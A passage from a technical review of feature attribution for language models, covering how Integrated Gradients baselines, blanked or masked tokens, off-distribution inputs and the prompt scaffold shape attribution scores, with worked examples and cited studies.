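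The counterexamples can be as simple as the ones above, which are lines with a single bend. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) suggests that the theorem is unsurprising, because nobody expects linear scores to describe a highly non-linear model, but it also proves that ordinary attributions fail for some very simple functions of correlated features. It recommends attributing to groups of features instead.

The theorem also covers only complete and linear methods, so it doesn't apply to gradients or LIME. Bilodeau and colleagues left conditional Shapley values for later work, though they expect similar results. Nguyen argues that the theorem doesn't cover Integrated Gradients on the mixture-of-experts model, because the method isn't complete on that model. This is correct, but it only means the theorem doesn't prove that the method fails there. The evidence that those attributions are useful comes from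 the deletion and insertion tests.

The most important reply is that the theorem concerns behaviour near the input, while many audits concern larger changes, such as removing a paragraph. The table shows how this affects different audit questions.

| Audit question | Can complete, linear attributions answer it? |
|---|---|
| Would a slightly higher income raise this applicant's score? | Not in general, by the theorem. The gradient can if the change is small enough. |
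| Is the diagnosis unaffected by small changes to a watermark? | Not in general, by the theorem. Repeated runs of the model can show this. |
| Would the output change if the baseline replaced this one passage? | The theorem doesn't cover this, but interactions can mislead, as with the two reversing instructions. One run of the model gives the answer. |
| Which parts of the prompt should the auditor test first? | The theorem doesn't cover this. Nguyen's results suggest that attributions help. |
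| How does the method divide the difference from the baseline? | Yes, apart from numerical error. |

The proof is for features that vary continuously, whereas prompts are made of discrete tokens. Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof would also work for features with more than a few possible values, and each position in a language model's prompt can have tens of thousands of possible tokens. The theorem should therefore also apply when an auditor uses a blank baseline to find out whether a different word would change the answer.

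Summing attributions over many tokens does not avoid the problem. Bilodeau and colleagues extended the theorem to groups of features, and it covers every rule for interpreting the scores, including one that compares the totals for the task evidence and the prompt scaffold.

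## Whether a language model treats blanked text as missing

Using a blank baseline for text assumes that the model treats a blank as a missing word, but most language models never learn to treat any input that way. They process blanks like any other input, so a row of blanks can affect the output in ways unrelated to the words it replaced. The table shows seven ways to remove "stopped" from the sentence "I've stopped calling my friends."

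| Method | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Zero embedding | A list of zeros, which is not the embedding of any word |
| Padding token | A filler token that normally brings short texts up to a common length |
| Mask token | A token that marks a hidden word, which some models learn to guess in training |
| Unknown token | A token that stands for text outside the model's vocabulary |
| Attention masking | The full sentence, but with the other positions unable to read "stopped" |
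| Deletion | "I've calling my friends", with every later word one place earlier |
| Fluent replacement | "I've started calling my friends" |

Fluent replacement leaves a normal sentence with the opposite meaning. It measures how the model's output changes when "stopped" appears instead of "started", rather than when the word is missing.

Researchers have not settled on one way to blank text. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) replaces the words of a question with padding, and *DMDIntel* (2026) replaces words with whitespace. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) replaces whole sentences with the token that marks the end of a text. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) uses attention masking, because deleting words would move the remaining ones and require splitting the text into tokens again. Shilpika and colleagues warn that the results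 of deletion tests depend on how text is removed, so comparisons are fair only when every test removes it the same way.

### Mask and padding tokens in BERT models

Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, checked how close two blank baselines come to a score of zero in BERT and DistilBERT, two older language models used mostly to classify text. The table gives the output for blank inputs of different lengths.

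| Input consists of | 1 token | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask tokens only | 1.36 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Padding tokens only | 1.40 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.12 |

For inputs of 25 tokens or more, the mask baseline scores close to zero, unlike the padding baseline. Neither is neutral for very short inputs. Sinha Roy and Kundu suggest that the mask does better because BERT's training replaces random words with it and has the model guess them, so the mask favours no particular word. Training may also have altered the padding token's embedding. For models without a mask token, such as GPT, they suggest zeros or padding, although padding did worse in their own measurements.

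Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025), in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, reached a different conclusion with RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT that also learned to guess masked words. Their model rates how goal-directed a text is. They compared baselines of zeros, mask tokens, padding and the average embedding, and chose zeros, which gave the output nearest to zero except on texts of about 10 to 20 tokens. They also measured how the output changed when they removed the highest-scored words or kept only those. The mask baseline left the smallest residual but did worst on both tests, by a small but statistically significant margin.

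A mask token used in training is not always the best baseline, even in the family of models best suited to it.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Most models that generate text are trained to predict the next token of ordinary text, not to fill in masks, so a prompt full of blanks is off-distribution, unlike anything in their training. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) argues that attributions from such inputs partly reflect the model's priors, meaning its default tendencies on inputs its training did not cover. Readers expect attributions to show what the model learned about the task, so they will misinterpret these.

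Suppose that masking "superb" in a film review lowers a model's score by 1.5. If a mask anywhere in the review lowers the score by 1 because masks are unusual input for the model, then the loss of "superb" accounts for only 0.5. The word "the" would get an attribution of 1 for the same reason.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how often removing words produces off-distribution inputs. They used two versions of Gemma-2b, a small Google model. They had fine-tuned one to classify particular kinds of text, and the other was the standard version trained to follow instructions. They ranked the words in each text with six attribution methods, then replaced the top 10% to 50%.

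They counted an altered text as off distribution if its negative log-likelihood, which is high when the model assigns the text a low probability, exceeded a threshold. For each model and dataset, they set the threshold at the 99th percentile of 200 unaltered texts, so about 1% of ordinary texts would exceed it. The table gives the lowest and highest shares of altered film reviews above the threshold across the six attribution methods.

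| Replacement | Fine-tuned model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Mask token | 0–0.5% | 93.3–99.5% |
| Unknown token | 0.6–3.4% | 97.3–100% |
| Attention masking | 0–0.1% | 62.6–80.9% |
| Deletion | 0.3–2.3% | 19.9–83.8% |
| Fluent replacement | 0.4–2.4% | 0.7–10.9% |

On news articles, the lowest figure for mask tokens in the instruction-tuned model was 85.7%, and fluent replacements stayed below 8%.

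The reassuring results in the left-hand column may not show that the fine-tuned model handles blanks well. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh cite evidence that fine-tuning makes models less sensitive to changes in style. The fine-tuned model may no longer distinguish odd text from ordinary text, in which case the test cannot detect the problem. The right-hand column is also limited, because a model can assign a text low probability and still classify it sensibly.

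The rankings of the attribution methods give stronger evidence that blanks distort results. For each text, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh counted how many top-scored words they had to replace before the model changed its answer, stopping at half the text. Methods that needed fewer replacements ranked higher. The rankings were similar for every kind of replacement with the fine-tuned model, but with the instruction-tuned model they were similar only among the three language models that wrote fluent replacements. Masks, unknown tokens, deletion and attention masking each tended to produce a different order, so a researcher could change which attribution method ranked highest by changing how the words were removed.

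Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline did no better than chance in some of these tests. On one set of film reviews, the method required replacing an average of 45.7% of the words for the fine-tuned model, compared with 44.6% when words were chosen at random. But the researchers used only five points along the line between the baseline and the input, far fewer than the 20 to 300 that the method's inventors recommend, so this is weak evidence against zero baselines.

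The models that wrote the fluent replacements were meant to change the classification, and Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh acknowledge that these models may have done so by exploiting shortcuts in the classifier.

Despite these results, *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces words with a mask token in large language models and says this avoids "introducing out-of-distribution artifacts". The claim may hold for a model trained with masks, but it was wrong for the instruction-tuned Gemma in more than nine out of ten altered film reviews.

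### Tests on newer models

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh tested Gemma-2b, which was already a small model at the time. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, including versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. They kept the top-scored 20% of a text and removed the rest, either by deleting it or by filling the gaps with passages from other texts in the same dataset. They then did the same with 50 random selections of equal size. The win rate is the share of random selections that preserve the model's prediction less well than the top-scored words do, so 50% is chance. Because the random selections undergo the same removal, any general damage from it should largely cancel out.

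The conclusions still depended on the method of removal. These are results for scores based on attention, the weights with which a model combines information from different words:

| Model and task | Win rate with deletion | Win rate with filled gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, whether one sentence follows from another | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2, long film reviews | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, whether one sentence follows from another | 77.3% | 77.5% |

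In the first row, the same scores are far better than chance by one figure and slightly worse than chance by the other. Such a gap is unusual, since the median difference across the short-text tests of attention scores was 1.7 percentage points. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both figures and treating a large gap as a measure of uncertainty.

The researchers did not use mask or padding tokens on the newer models, arguing that these produce degenerate outputs in models that write text. Their evidence comes from GPT-2, a 2019 model, where the win rate for attention scores fell from 59.8% with deletion to 12.9% with unknown tokens and 13.4% with padding. So comparing with random selections evidently doesn't cancel every effect of the blanks.

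*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) proposes correcting the bias that blanks cause in the model's output, using a linear adjustment to the logits, instead of looking for a better blank. This was enough in its experiments, though it may not be for every kind of model. The method also requires the logits, which companies that sell access to large language models often withhold.

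None of these studies tested a model with more than 8 billion parameters, and the largest models in use today may respond to blanks differently. Two versions of the same Gemma model gave almost opposite results, which suggests that an auditor can't assume larger models will respond the same way or differently.

### Models that learn from masked text

Another solution is to train the model on text with blanks. Madsen and colleagues did this with Steerling-8B, a masked-diffusion language model. Such a model learns to fill in randomly masked tokens, and it writes by starting from a row of masks and replacing them with words. They argue that its mask token therefore becomes a learned representation of "no information at this position", and they use the mask's embedding as the baseline for Integrated Gradients. They say zeros and padding have no such meaning in models that only predict the next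 token.

Training a model on masked text is the best available answer to Hase, Xie and Bansal, because masked text is then no longer off distribution. It does not help with most commercial language models, which predict the next token. The argument also comes from Guide Labs, which built Steerling-8B and presents it as proof that interpretability can be designed into a model. The company's four interpretability metrics all test a component that links outputs to human-readable concepts, and none tests whether the mask baseline gives more accurate attributions for the words in a prompt. Madsen and colleagues also require a faithful attribution to predict what happens when the input changes, which training on masks does not guarantee.

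The points between the baseline and the input can still be unrealistic, like double-exposed photographs. Madsen and colleagues describe the line between them as passing through states the model was trained on, but in training every token was either hidden or visible, never a blend of the two.

Masked-diffusion language models may not treat a mask token as missing text. *Masks Can Be Distracting* (2025) found that extra mask tokens received larger gradients than ordinary text in these models. Extra masks also lowered the performance of one such model, LLaDA, generally by more when the input contained more irrelevant text. One possible reason is that a mask marks a word to be predicted rather than an empty space.

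### A fully masked prompt

Replacing one word with a mask is a small change for Steerling-8B. Masking the whole prompt as a baseline is a larger change, because it hides the instructions as well as the evidence. LLaDA's instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to answer requests, masked only the answer, so the model always saw the full prompt. Steerling-8B's instruction tuning masked tokens throughout the input so that the model would be used to masks in any position.

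How often did it see a prompt with every token hidden? In this stage, each training example had its own masking rate t, drawn evenly from 0 to 1, and each token was hidden with probability t. For a prompt of N tokens, the chance that all of them were hidden is

∫₀¹ tᴺ dt = 1/(N + 1)

which is about 1% for a prompt of 100 tokens and 0.1% for one of 1,000. Training on many examples would still include plenty of these cases. But the masking rate in them was usually very high, about 99% on average for a 100-token prompt, so nearly all of the answer was hidden too.

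That is close to the right baseline for explaining the first word of an answer, when the model has not yet written anything. It is a poor match for later words. If the analyst hides a 100-token prompt but keeps even one particular word of the answer visible, the chance of that combination is

∫₀¹ t¹⁰⁰(1 − t) dt = 1/(101 × 102)

or about 1 in 10,000, and it falls steeply with each further visible word. Earlier stages of training did include hidden passages next to readable ones, because each block of 64 tokens had its own masking rate. Those stages used mostly web pages, papers and code, though, and few conversations with instructions.

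*Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses a fully masked prompt as its baseline while keeping the partly written answer in place. By completeness, its scores sum exactly to the effect of inserting the prompt. But that total depends on how the model continues an answer when the question is masked, which instruction tuning may hardly have covered.

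Training on more heavily masked text would make such baselines more familiar to the model, but it can make the model worse. During Steerling-8B's first stage of training, the typical masking rate rose from 20% to 80%, and the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, began to fall once the rate passed about 50%. Madsen and colleagues then compared two ways of continuing from that point, with equal amounts of further training. They chose masking rates spread evenly from 0% to 100%, which raised the MMLU score from 29.8% to 41.6%, while rates centred on 80% lowered it to 28.0%.

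## How the baseline decides what is credited to instructions

Masking a whole prompt hides the instructions along with the evidence. An auditor who wants to know how much each contributes to an output has to choose which one the baseline masks, and that choice can shift all of the credit from one to the other.

A model small enough to work out by hand makes this exact. Let s be 1 if the prompt contains its instructions and 0 if a blank takes their place. Let e be the same for the evidence, and let the model score be

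f = s + 3se

In the depression screening prompt, s stands for the task line and the answer format, e for the transcript, and f for the score, which is the logit of DEPRESSION minus the logit of CONTROL. Without instructions, the score is 0 with or without a transcript, because nothing in the prompt calls for either label. With instructions and a blank transcript, the score is 1, a slight lean towards DEPRESSION. With instructions and a transcript that points towards DEPRESSION, it is 4. If the transcript points the other way, e is −1 and the score is 1 − 3 = −2, which favours CONTROL.

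### Four baselines for one prompt

If the baseline blanks everything, Integrated Gradients raises s and e together from 0 to 1, so both equal α at every point on the line. The slope for the instructions is 1 + 3e and the slope for the evidence is 3s, which gives

credit to instructions = ∫₀¹ (1 + 3α) dα = 2.5

credit to evidence = ∫₀¹ 3α dα = 1.5

The Shapley value gives the same result. The instructions add 1 when switched on first and 4 when switched on second, an average of 2.5. The evidence adds 0 when switched on first and 3 when switched on second, an average of 1.5. The two methods also agree for the other baselines in the table.

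| Baseline | Score at the baseline | Credit to instructions | Credit to evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything blanked | 0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Instructions kept, evidence blanked | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Instructions blanked, evidence kept | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Instructions kept, evidence reversed | −2 | 0 | 6 |

Every row satisfies completeness. The instructions receive 62.5% of the attribution mass when the baseline blanks everything, none when it keeps the instructions, and all when it blanks only the instructions.

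The model still relies on the instructions when they score zero, since deleting them would lower the output from 4 to 0. Their own effect of 1 is part of f(x′), which an attribution map doesn't show. An auditor who saw only the 3 points credited to the transcript would not learn that the model leans towards DEPRESSION even without a transcript. Running the model once on the baseline would reveal this.

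### Where the joint effect goes

The evidence is credited with 1.5 points when the baseline blanks everything and 3 when the baseline keeps the instructions, although the evidence is blank in both baselines. The interaction term, 3se, causes this difference. Of the 4 points to explain, the instructions produce 1 on their own, and the other 3 require both the instructions and the evidence.

If the baseline blanks everything, both methods split those 3 points equally between the instructions and the evidence. If the baseline already contains the instructions, the 3 points appear only as the evidence is added, so the evidence gets all of them. If it already contains the evidence, the instructions get all 3, plus the 1 point they produce alone.

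A model without an interaction behaves differently. The score g = s + 3e is also 4 for the full prompt. Blanking everything gives the instructions 1 and the evidence 3, and keeping the instructions in the baseline still gives the evidence 3. For f, the credits from a baseline (s′, e′) are

credit to instructions = (1 − s′) · [1 + 3(1 + e′)/2]

credit to evidence = (1 − e′) · 3(1 + s′)/2

so each part's credit depends on the baseline value of the other. For g, the credits are simply 1 − s′ and 3(1 − e′). The formulas for f also work in the less familiar direction. If the baseline blanks the instructions and reverses the transcript, the instructions' credit falls from 2.5 to 1, although they still start from a blank.

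The 6 points in the last row of the table have a simpler cause, which is that the evidence changes from −1 to 1, twice as much as it does from a blank. Its credit would also double in the model without an interaction.

Four runs of the model are enough to measure the interaction:

f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0) = 4 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 3

Such large interactions are likely in real prompts, because instructions determine what a model does with the evidence. Both methods split the joint effect equally by convention, so the equal split is not a finding about the model. An analyst can avoid the split by removing one part at a time, a method called feature ablation, but this counts the joint effect twice. Removing the instructions lowers the score by 4 and removing the evidence lowers it by 3, so the attributions add up to 7 although the score is only 4.

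### Deleting the scaffold's scores afterwards

Many analysts want scores for the evidence only. They can hold the scaffold fixed by giving its tokens their real embeddings in the baseline, so that the embeddings don't change along the line from baseline to input. Or they can blank every token in the baseline, compute all the scores, and delete the scaffold's scores.

These procedures are easy to confuse because both produce a report without scaffold tokens. In the example, holding the instructions fixed gives the evidence a score of 3, while deleting the instructions' scores leaves the evidence with 1.5. Deletion doesn't change the calculation, which still measured the effect of the evidence at points where the instructions were half missing. The 1.5 is not the difference between any two of the model's four outputs, so nobody can check it by running the model.

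Rescaling the remaining scores doesn't solve the problem when there are several pieces of evidence. Suppose an instruction tells the model to count sleep problems as a symptom. Let a stand for the sentence "I wake at four most nights", which matters only under that instruction, and b for "I've stopped calling my friends", which matters with or without it. If the score is 4sa + 3b, the two procedures rank the sentences in opposite orders:

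| Procedure | Waking at four | Not calling friends |
|---|---|---|
| Blank everything, then delete the instruction's score | 2 | 3 |
| Hold the instruction fixed | 4 | 3 |

The two procedures would agree if there were no interaction. An auditor who gets the same scores from both can therefore be fairly confident that the treatment of the scaffold makes little difference.

### Token shares in a real model

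Shares of attribution mass depend heavily on which tokens an analyst leaves out of the total. The first column of figures below gives the shares Nguyen measured in OLMoE-1B-7B with an all-zero baseline for the whole text, and the other two columns rescale those shares.

| Part | All tokens | Without generated text | Without generated text or template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 25% | 35% | 71% |
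| System prompt | 10% | 14% | 29% |
| Template tokens | 36% | 51% | – |
| Generated text | 29% | – | – |

The same calculation could therefore support either the claim that the question accounts for a quarter of the attribution or the claim that it accounts for nearly three quarters.

Nguyen explains the start marker's large share of the template's 36% by its role as an attention sink. A language model uses information from earlier tokens through units called attention heads. Each head spreads a total weight of 1 over the tokens available to it, even when none of them is useful. The leftover weight tends to collect on the start marker, which is available to every later token. Replacing the marker's embedding with zeros may disrupt many heads at once, so the model may well rely on the marker in the sense that its output would change without it.

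But the marker is identical in every prompt, so it can't explain why the model answered one question differently from another, and an auditor loses little by holding it fixed. Aghababaei and colleagues did this in their study of goal-directed language. Their baseline kept the real embeddings of the padding and of the special tokens at the start and end of the text, whichever blank they used for the words, so these tokens scored zero.

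Nguyen held the generated words fixed in the same way, which changed the ranking of the prompt tokens, as described earlier. Deleting the generated words' scores would have left that ranking unchanged, so the change is evidence that the two methods can give quite different results in a real language model. Some of the change may be numerical error, given the large residuals on this model. Nguyen blanked the system prompt and the template in both versions, so there is no equivalent figure for holding the instructions fixed.

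### A dementia classifier

Some studies leave the scaffold out of their results without making clear how the calculation treated it. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026), in *Behind the [MASK]*, examined a BERT model that detects dementia from transcripts of people describing a picture. Its prompt names the source of the recording, gives the transcript, and ends with "Patient has diagnosis" and a mask token, which the model fills in. Words such as "dementia" and "disordered" count towards dementia, and "healthy" counts against it.

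The researchers used Integrated Gradients to attribute the probability of dementia, and removed the template's tokens before reporting the results. They do not state the baseline, even in an appendix table of settings that lists the output they explained, the minimum number of times a word had to occur, and the fractions of text they altered in tests.

Readers can't tell what the transcript's scores measure unless they know whether the baseline kept the template. If it did, the scores describe the effect of the transcript under that template, like the 3 in the example. If it blanked the template, the scores include only part of the joint effect, like the 1.5. A baseline made of mask tokens would mix the two cases, because it would blank the template's words but leave the mask at the end unchanged.

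The words that counted most towards dementia included "reach", "something" and "cookies", and those that counted most against it included "okay" and "lid". The picture shows a cookie theft, so several of these words simply describe it. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde conclude that the scores mainly reflect the vocabulary of the task, conversational fillers and quirks of transcription.

The researchers checked the scores with deletion and insertion tests on 48 transcripts, averaging over five trained copies of each model. For comparison, they trained two ordinary classifiers, one on the transcript alone and one on the transcript inside the same template. The figures below are changes in the probability of dementia, in percentage points, when they altered the words with the highest positive scores. If those words supported a diagnosis of dementia, all the figures should be positive.

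| Model | Test | 5% of tokens | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fills in the mask | Deletion | 0.8 | 0.6 | −3.2 |
| Fills in the mask | Insertion | −1.9 | −3.5 | −9.2 |
| Classifier, transcript only | Deletion | 2.6 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Classifier, transcript only | Insertion | 3.7 | 8.1 | 12.2 |
| Classifier, with template | Deletion | 3.0 | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| Classifier, with template | Insertion | 2.8 | 7.9 | 12.3 |

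For the model that fills in the mask, restoring the words that supposedly pointed to dementia made the diagnosis less likely. That model was the most accurate of the three, at 83% compared with 81% for the others. The deletion results are less clear, because many of them are small compared with the variation between trained copies. For example, the 0.8-point result in the first row has a standard deviation of 1.6.

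The paper defines deletion as the drop in probability after masking the selected words, and insertion as the rise after restoring them to a text in which they were masked. If only those words were masked, restoring them would bring back the original text, and the two tests would give identical figures. The figures differ, so the insertion test must have started from a text with other words masked too. The paper doesn't specify which other words these were, or whether they included the template.

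Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde argue that the wording of the template can't fully explain the poor results, since the classifier did much better with the same template. They suspect the mask-filling design. The baseline is another possible cause. The mask-filling model produces its answer at a position inside the template, so blanking the template could distort its scores more than those of a classifier that produces its answer elsewhere. Repeating the tests with the template held fixed would help separate these explanations.

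The researchers also compared the Integrated Gradients scores for one of the five trained copies with scores from a version of SHAP. They say they ran SHAP on the full prompt and filtered out the template afterwards. Of the 20 words with the most extreme average scores under Integrated Gradients, 11 had the same sign under SHAP, about as many as chance would produce. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.36. "Cookies" counted towards dementia under Integrated Gradients and against it under SHAP. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde take the disagreement as a sign that the scores depend on the attribution method. The scores may also depend on the baseline, which the paper doesn't report for either method.

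### Zeroing the gradients of a wrapper

*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* states its baseline, an all-zero embedding. The researchers placed each text inside a wrapper that told the model it was an AI researcher and asked for a one-word answer on whether the text came from an evaluation or from real use. They set the gradients of the wrapper's tokens to zero so that the scores would reflect the text and not their instructions.

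This has the same effect as deleting the wrapper's scores afterwards, because a token with a gradient of zero scores zero. But the other tokens' gradients don't change, and they depend on what the model received at each point on the line. If the whole prompt started from zero, as the description implies, then a tenth of the way along the line both the text and the wrapper had a tenth of their normal strength. In the example, the text would then be credited with 1.5 instead of 3.

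The wrapper matters because it tells the model to answer "Evaluation" or "Deployment", and the score is the logit of the first word minus the logit of the second. Without that instruction, the model is unlikely to write either word, and the difference between their logits may be unrelated to where the text came from. Gradients from the early part of the line therefore partly reflect how the model behaves without the instruction.

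The researchers could have held the wrapper fixed by keeping the real embeddings of its tokens in the baseline and setting only the text's embeddings to zero. The scores would then have summed to the effect of inserting the text into the wrapper. The model's output for the baseline would also have shown whether the wrapper alone biases the model towards one of the answers.

The study combined the scores from 300 texts into lists of tokens that push the model towards "Evaluation" or "Deployment", leaving out tokens that appeared fewer than three times. Averaging over many texts reduces random noise but does not remove the influence of the wrapper, which was the same every time.

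Some of the texts themselves contain instructions, such as a request to select the correct answer from four options. These instructions count as task evidence because the model's task is to judge where the text came from. Whether a sentence belongs to the evidence or the scaffold depends on its role in the decision, so an analyst can't separate the two automatically by looking for commands.

### Tools that keep the scaffold in place

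Some attribution tools avoid the problem by never altering the scaffold. *ContextCite* (2024) measures how the passages in a model's context affected its response. It divides the context into sources, removes different sets of them, and records how probable the original response is each time. It then fits a linear model to the results:

score ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here v_i is 1 if source i is present and 0 if not, and the weight w_i is that source's attribution score. The rest of the prompt stays the same in every run. If the evidence in the earlier example were the only source, the fit would give w = 3 and b = 1. The constant b estimates the score with all sources removed, so it shows the scaffold's own effect, which is part of f(x′) and therefore not included in the attribution scores. With many sources, b is less reliable unless some runs remove nearly all of them.

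The method assumes that only a few sources matter for any one statement, so it can set most weights to zero and use few runs. To test this, the researchers had Llama 3 8B respond to 1,000 examples from a news article dataset and 1,000 from a factual question dataset, then split the responses into sentences. They counted a source as relevant to a sentence if removing that source alone made the sentence at least twice or at most half as probable. This test misses a fact that two sources share, because removing either one leaves the other.

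Captum, an open-source library from Meta, lets an analyst write the scaffold as a text template in which only the contents of the slots can change. The documentation page *Utilities* gives the template "{} feels {} right now", with "He" and "depressed" as the inputs and "It" and "neutral" as their baselines. Replacing "He" with its baseline produces "It feels depressed right now". The words "feels" and "right now" get no score because they never change. For the screening prompt, an analyst could put each sentence of the transcript in a slot and leave the task line outside the slots.

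A template fixes the text around the slots, but the slots still need a baseline. By default, Captum removes their contents. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) recommends replacements that fit the context, because removing words can produce an off-distribution input. In the paper's example, the prompt describes Dave, a lawyer in Palm Coast, Florida, and asks for his interests. The baseline replaces him with Sarah, a doctor in Seattle. The paper also suggests grouping related slots, such as city and state, so that the model never receives "Seattle, FL".

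Features within the evidence can still interact when the scaffold is held fixed. A Captum tutorial describes a hypothetical model that predicts golf if a person is a lawyer or lives in Palm Coast. When both are true, changing only one has no effect, so feature ablation gives both a score of zero. The tutorial recommends Shapley values for such cases, and they would give the job and the city half the credit each.

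Researchers can also use a template as the baseline to attribute an output to part of the scaffold while the evidence stays fixed. Miglani and colleagues asked a model to judge a favourable film review, with four worked examples in the prompt, and used the prompt without the examples as the baseline. All four examples had negative Shapley values, from −0.04 to −0.28, so together they made the correct answer, "Positive", less likely. The example that was a favourable review, labelled "Positive", had the most negative value.

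This corresponds to the row of the first table in which the baseline blanks only the instructions. The review gets no credit, although the answer depends on it. The examples also share credit for the effect of the line that introduces them, because in Captum's version of the test, the prompt contains that line whenever at least one example is present.

### Fixing the scaffold with Integrated Gradients

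Captum's templates work only with methods that replace text and rerun the model. Its code for gradient methods, including Integrated Gradients, accepts only a sequence of tokens. The closest equivalent to a template there is the skip_tokens setting, which specifies the tokens to leave out.

Despite its name, the setting holds tokens fixed rather than only hiding their scores. Captum leaves the skipped tokens unchanged when it replaces the others with the baseline token. Its Integrated Gradients code then computes the embeddings for both ends of the line, so a skipped token has the same embedding at each end and scores zero. The tutorial uses the setting to hold the start marker fixed.

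The setting is less suitable for whole instructions, because it selects tokens by identity, not position. If an analyst lists the tokens in "Decide from the interview whether this person is depressed", the software also holds fixed every "from", "this" and "is" in the transcript. To hold only the full scaffold fixed, the analyst therefore needs custom code that sets the baseline separately for each position, as Nguyen did for the generated words.

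The default baseline needs checking too. By default, Captum replaces tokens with token 0 in the model's vocabulary, which is commonly the unknown token, according to its documentation. In GPT-2's vocabulary, token 0 is the exclamation mark, so an analyst who kept the default would compare the prompt with a row of exclamation marks.

Captum also holds already generated words fixed. Its code adds them to the prompt at their real values and reports scores only for the prompt, although Nguyen lists Captum among the tools that usually give credit to such words.

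### Matching the test to the baseline

Deletion and insertion tests should treat the scaffold the same way the attribution method did when it produced the scores being checked. Nguyen's rule is to alter only the features that can receive credit, keep everything else fixed, and measure the same model score that the attribution explained. To explain a whole response, the analyst should measure how probable the original response remains after the features are altered, instead of generating a new one.

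In some tests in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) zeroed only tokens within the paragraph being asked about or the film review, and kept the rest of the prompt fixed. They did this to avoid cutting off the unfinished sentence just before the model's answer, which could change the output for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

An experiment with Llama 3.1 8B measured how much of the correct answer's probability remained when the top-ranked tokens were removed (lower is better) and when only those tokens were kept (higher is better).

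| Data | Ranking | Removing top tokens | Keeping only top tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a paragraph | Random | 50.6 | 52.4 |
| Questions about a paragraph | Integrated Gradients | 17.9 | 79.5 |
| Film reviews | Random | 84.4 | 85.9 |
| Film reviews | Integrated Gradients | 81.3 | 92.4 |

Integrated Gradients clearly found important words in the paragraphs, but it was only slightly better than a random ranking on the film reviews. Jantsch and colleagues' explanation is that sentiment is spread over many words, so removing a few makes little difference. The scaffold, meaning the words outside the review, could also be part of the reason. If it alone makes the correct label fairly probable, the label's probability will stay high whichever words of the review are missing. Running the prompt with the entire review set to zero would show how much of the probability comes from the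 scaffold.

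## What happens when instructions or evidence are changed

The simplest way to find out how much of an answer comes from the scaffold is to keep the prompt and remove the evidence. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace et al., 2021) did this with GPT-3, an early large language model. One prompt contained two short film reviews labelled "Negative" and "Positive", and a third review for the model to label. The researchers replaced the third review with "N/A", a content-free input that gives no reason to prefer either label. GPT-3 still gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%.

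That result is f(x′) for a baseline that keeps the scaffold and replaces the evidence with "N/A". Let the model score be the logit of "Positive" minus the logit of "Negative", which equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The baseline score is then log(0.618/0.382), or 0.48. If a real review raised the probability of "Positive" to 90%, the score would be 2.20, and complete attributions for the words of the review would sum to 1.72. They would exclude the remaining 0.48, which comes from the scaffold.

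If a weaker review gives "Positive" a probability of 55%, the score is 0.20 and the attributions sum to −0.28. The model answers "Positive" even though replacing "N/A" with the review lowers that answer's score.

Zhao and colleagues corrected for the scaffold's effect by dividing each label's probability by its probability for the content-free input and choosing the label with the larger result. The corrected answer is "Positive" only if f(x) − f(x′), the difference in model score that complete attributions divide up, is above zero. The correction raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points, which means that much of the scaffold's contribution was error.

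The researchers also changed other parts of the prompt while keeping the evidence the same. Reordering the worked examples could raise accuracy in classifying film reviews from 54.3% to 93.4%. When three favourable examples came before an unfavourable one, a small version of GPT-3 labelled nearly 90% of reviews "Negative". The researchers did not compute attribution scores, so we can't tell from these results whether the scores would have revealed this sensitivity to order.

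*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that current instruction-tuned and reasoning models still heavily favor particular answers to yes/no questions.

An input meant to be content-free can also carry content by accident. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes tasks in which a model compares two texts, for example to decide whether a sentence answers a question. Putting "N/A" in both places pushes the model towards saying that the texts match, perhaps because they are identical. Zhao and colleagues averaged the results for "N/A", "[MASK]" and an empty string, which makes the estimate less dependent on any one filler but doesn't remove a bias common to all three.

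### Changing both instructions and evidence

Researchers have to vary both the evidence and the instructions to learn how the instructions affect a model's use of the evidence. Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, gave nine models questions about medical treatments, with or without reports of the relevant clinical trials. In some versions they replaced the treatment's name throughout with a made-up word, an unrelated drug, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a poison. They also tried telling the models to be sceptical or to act as an experienced clinician.

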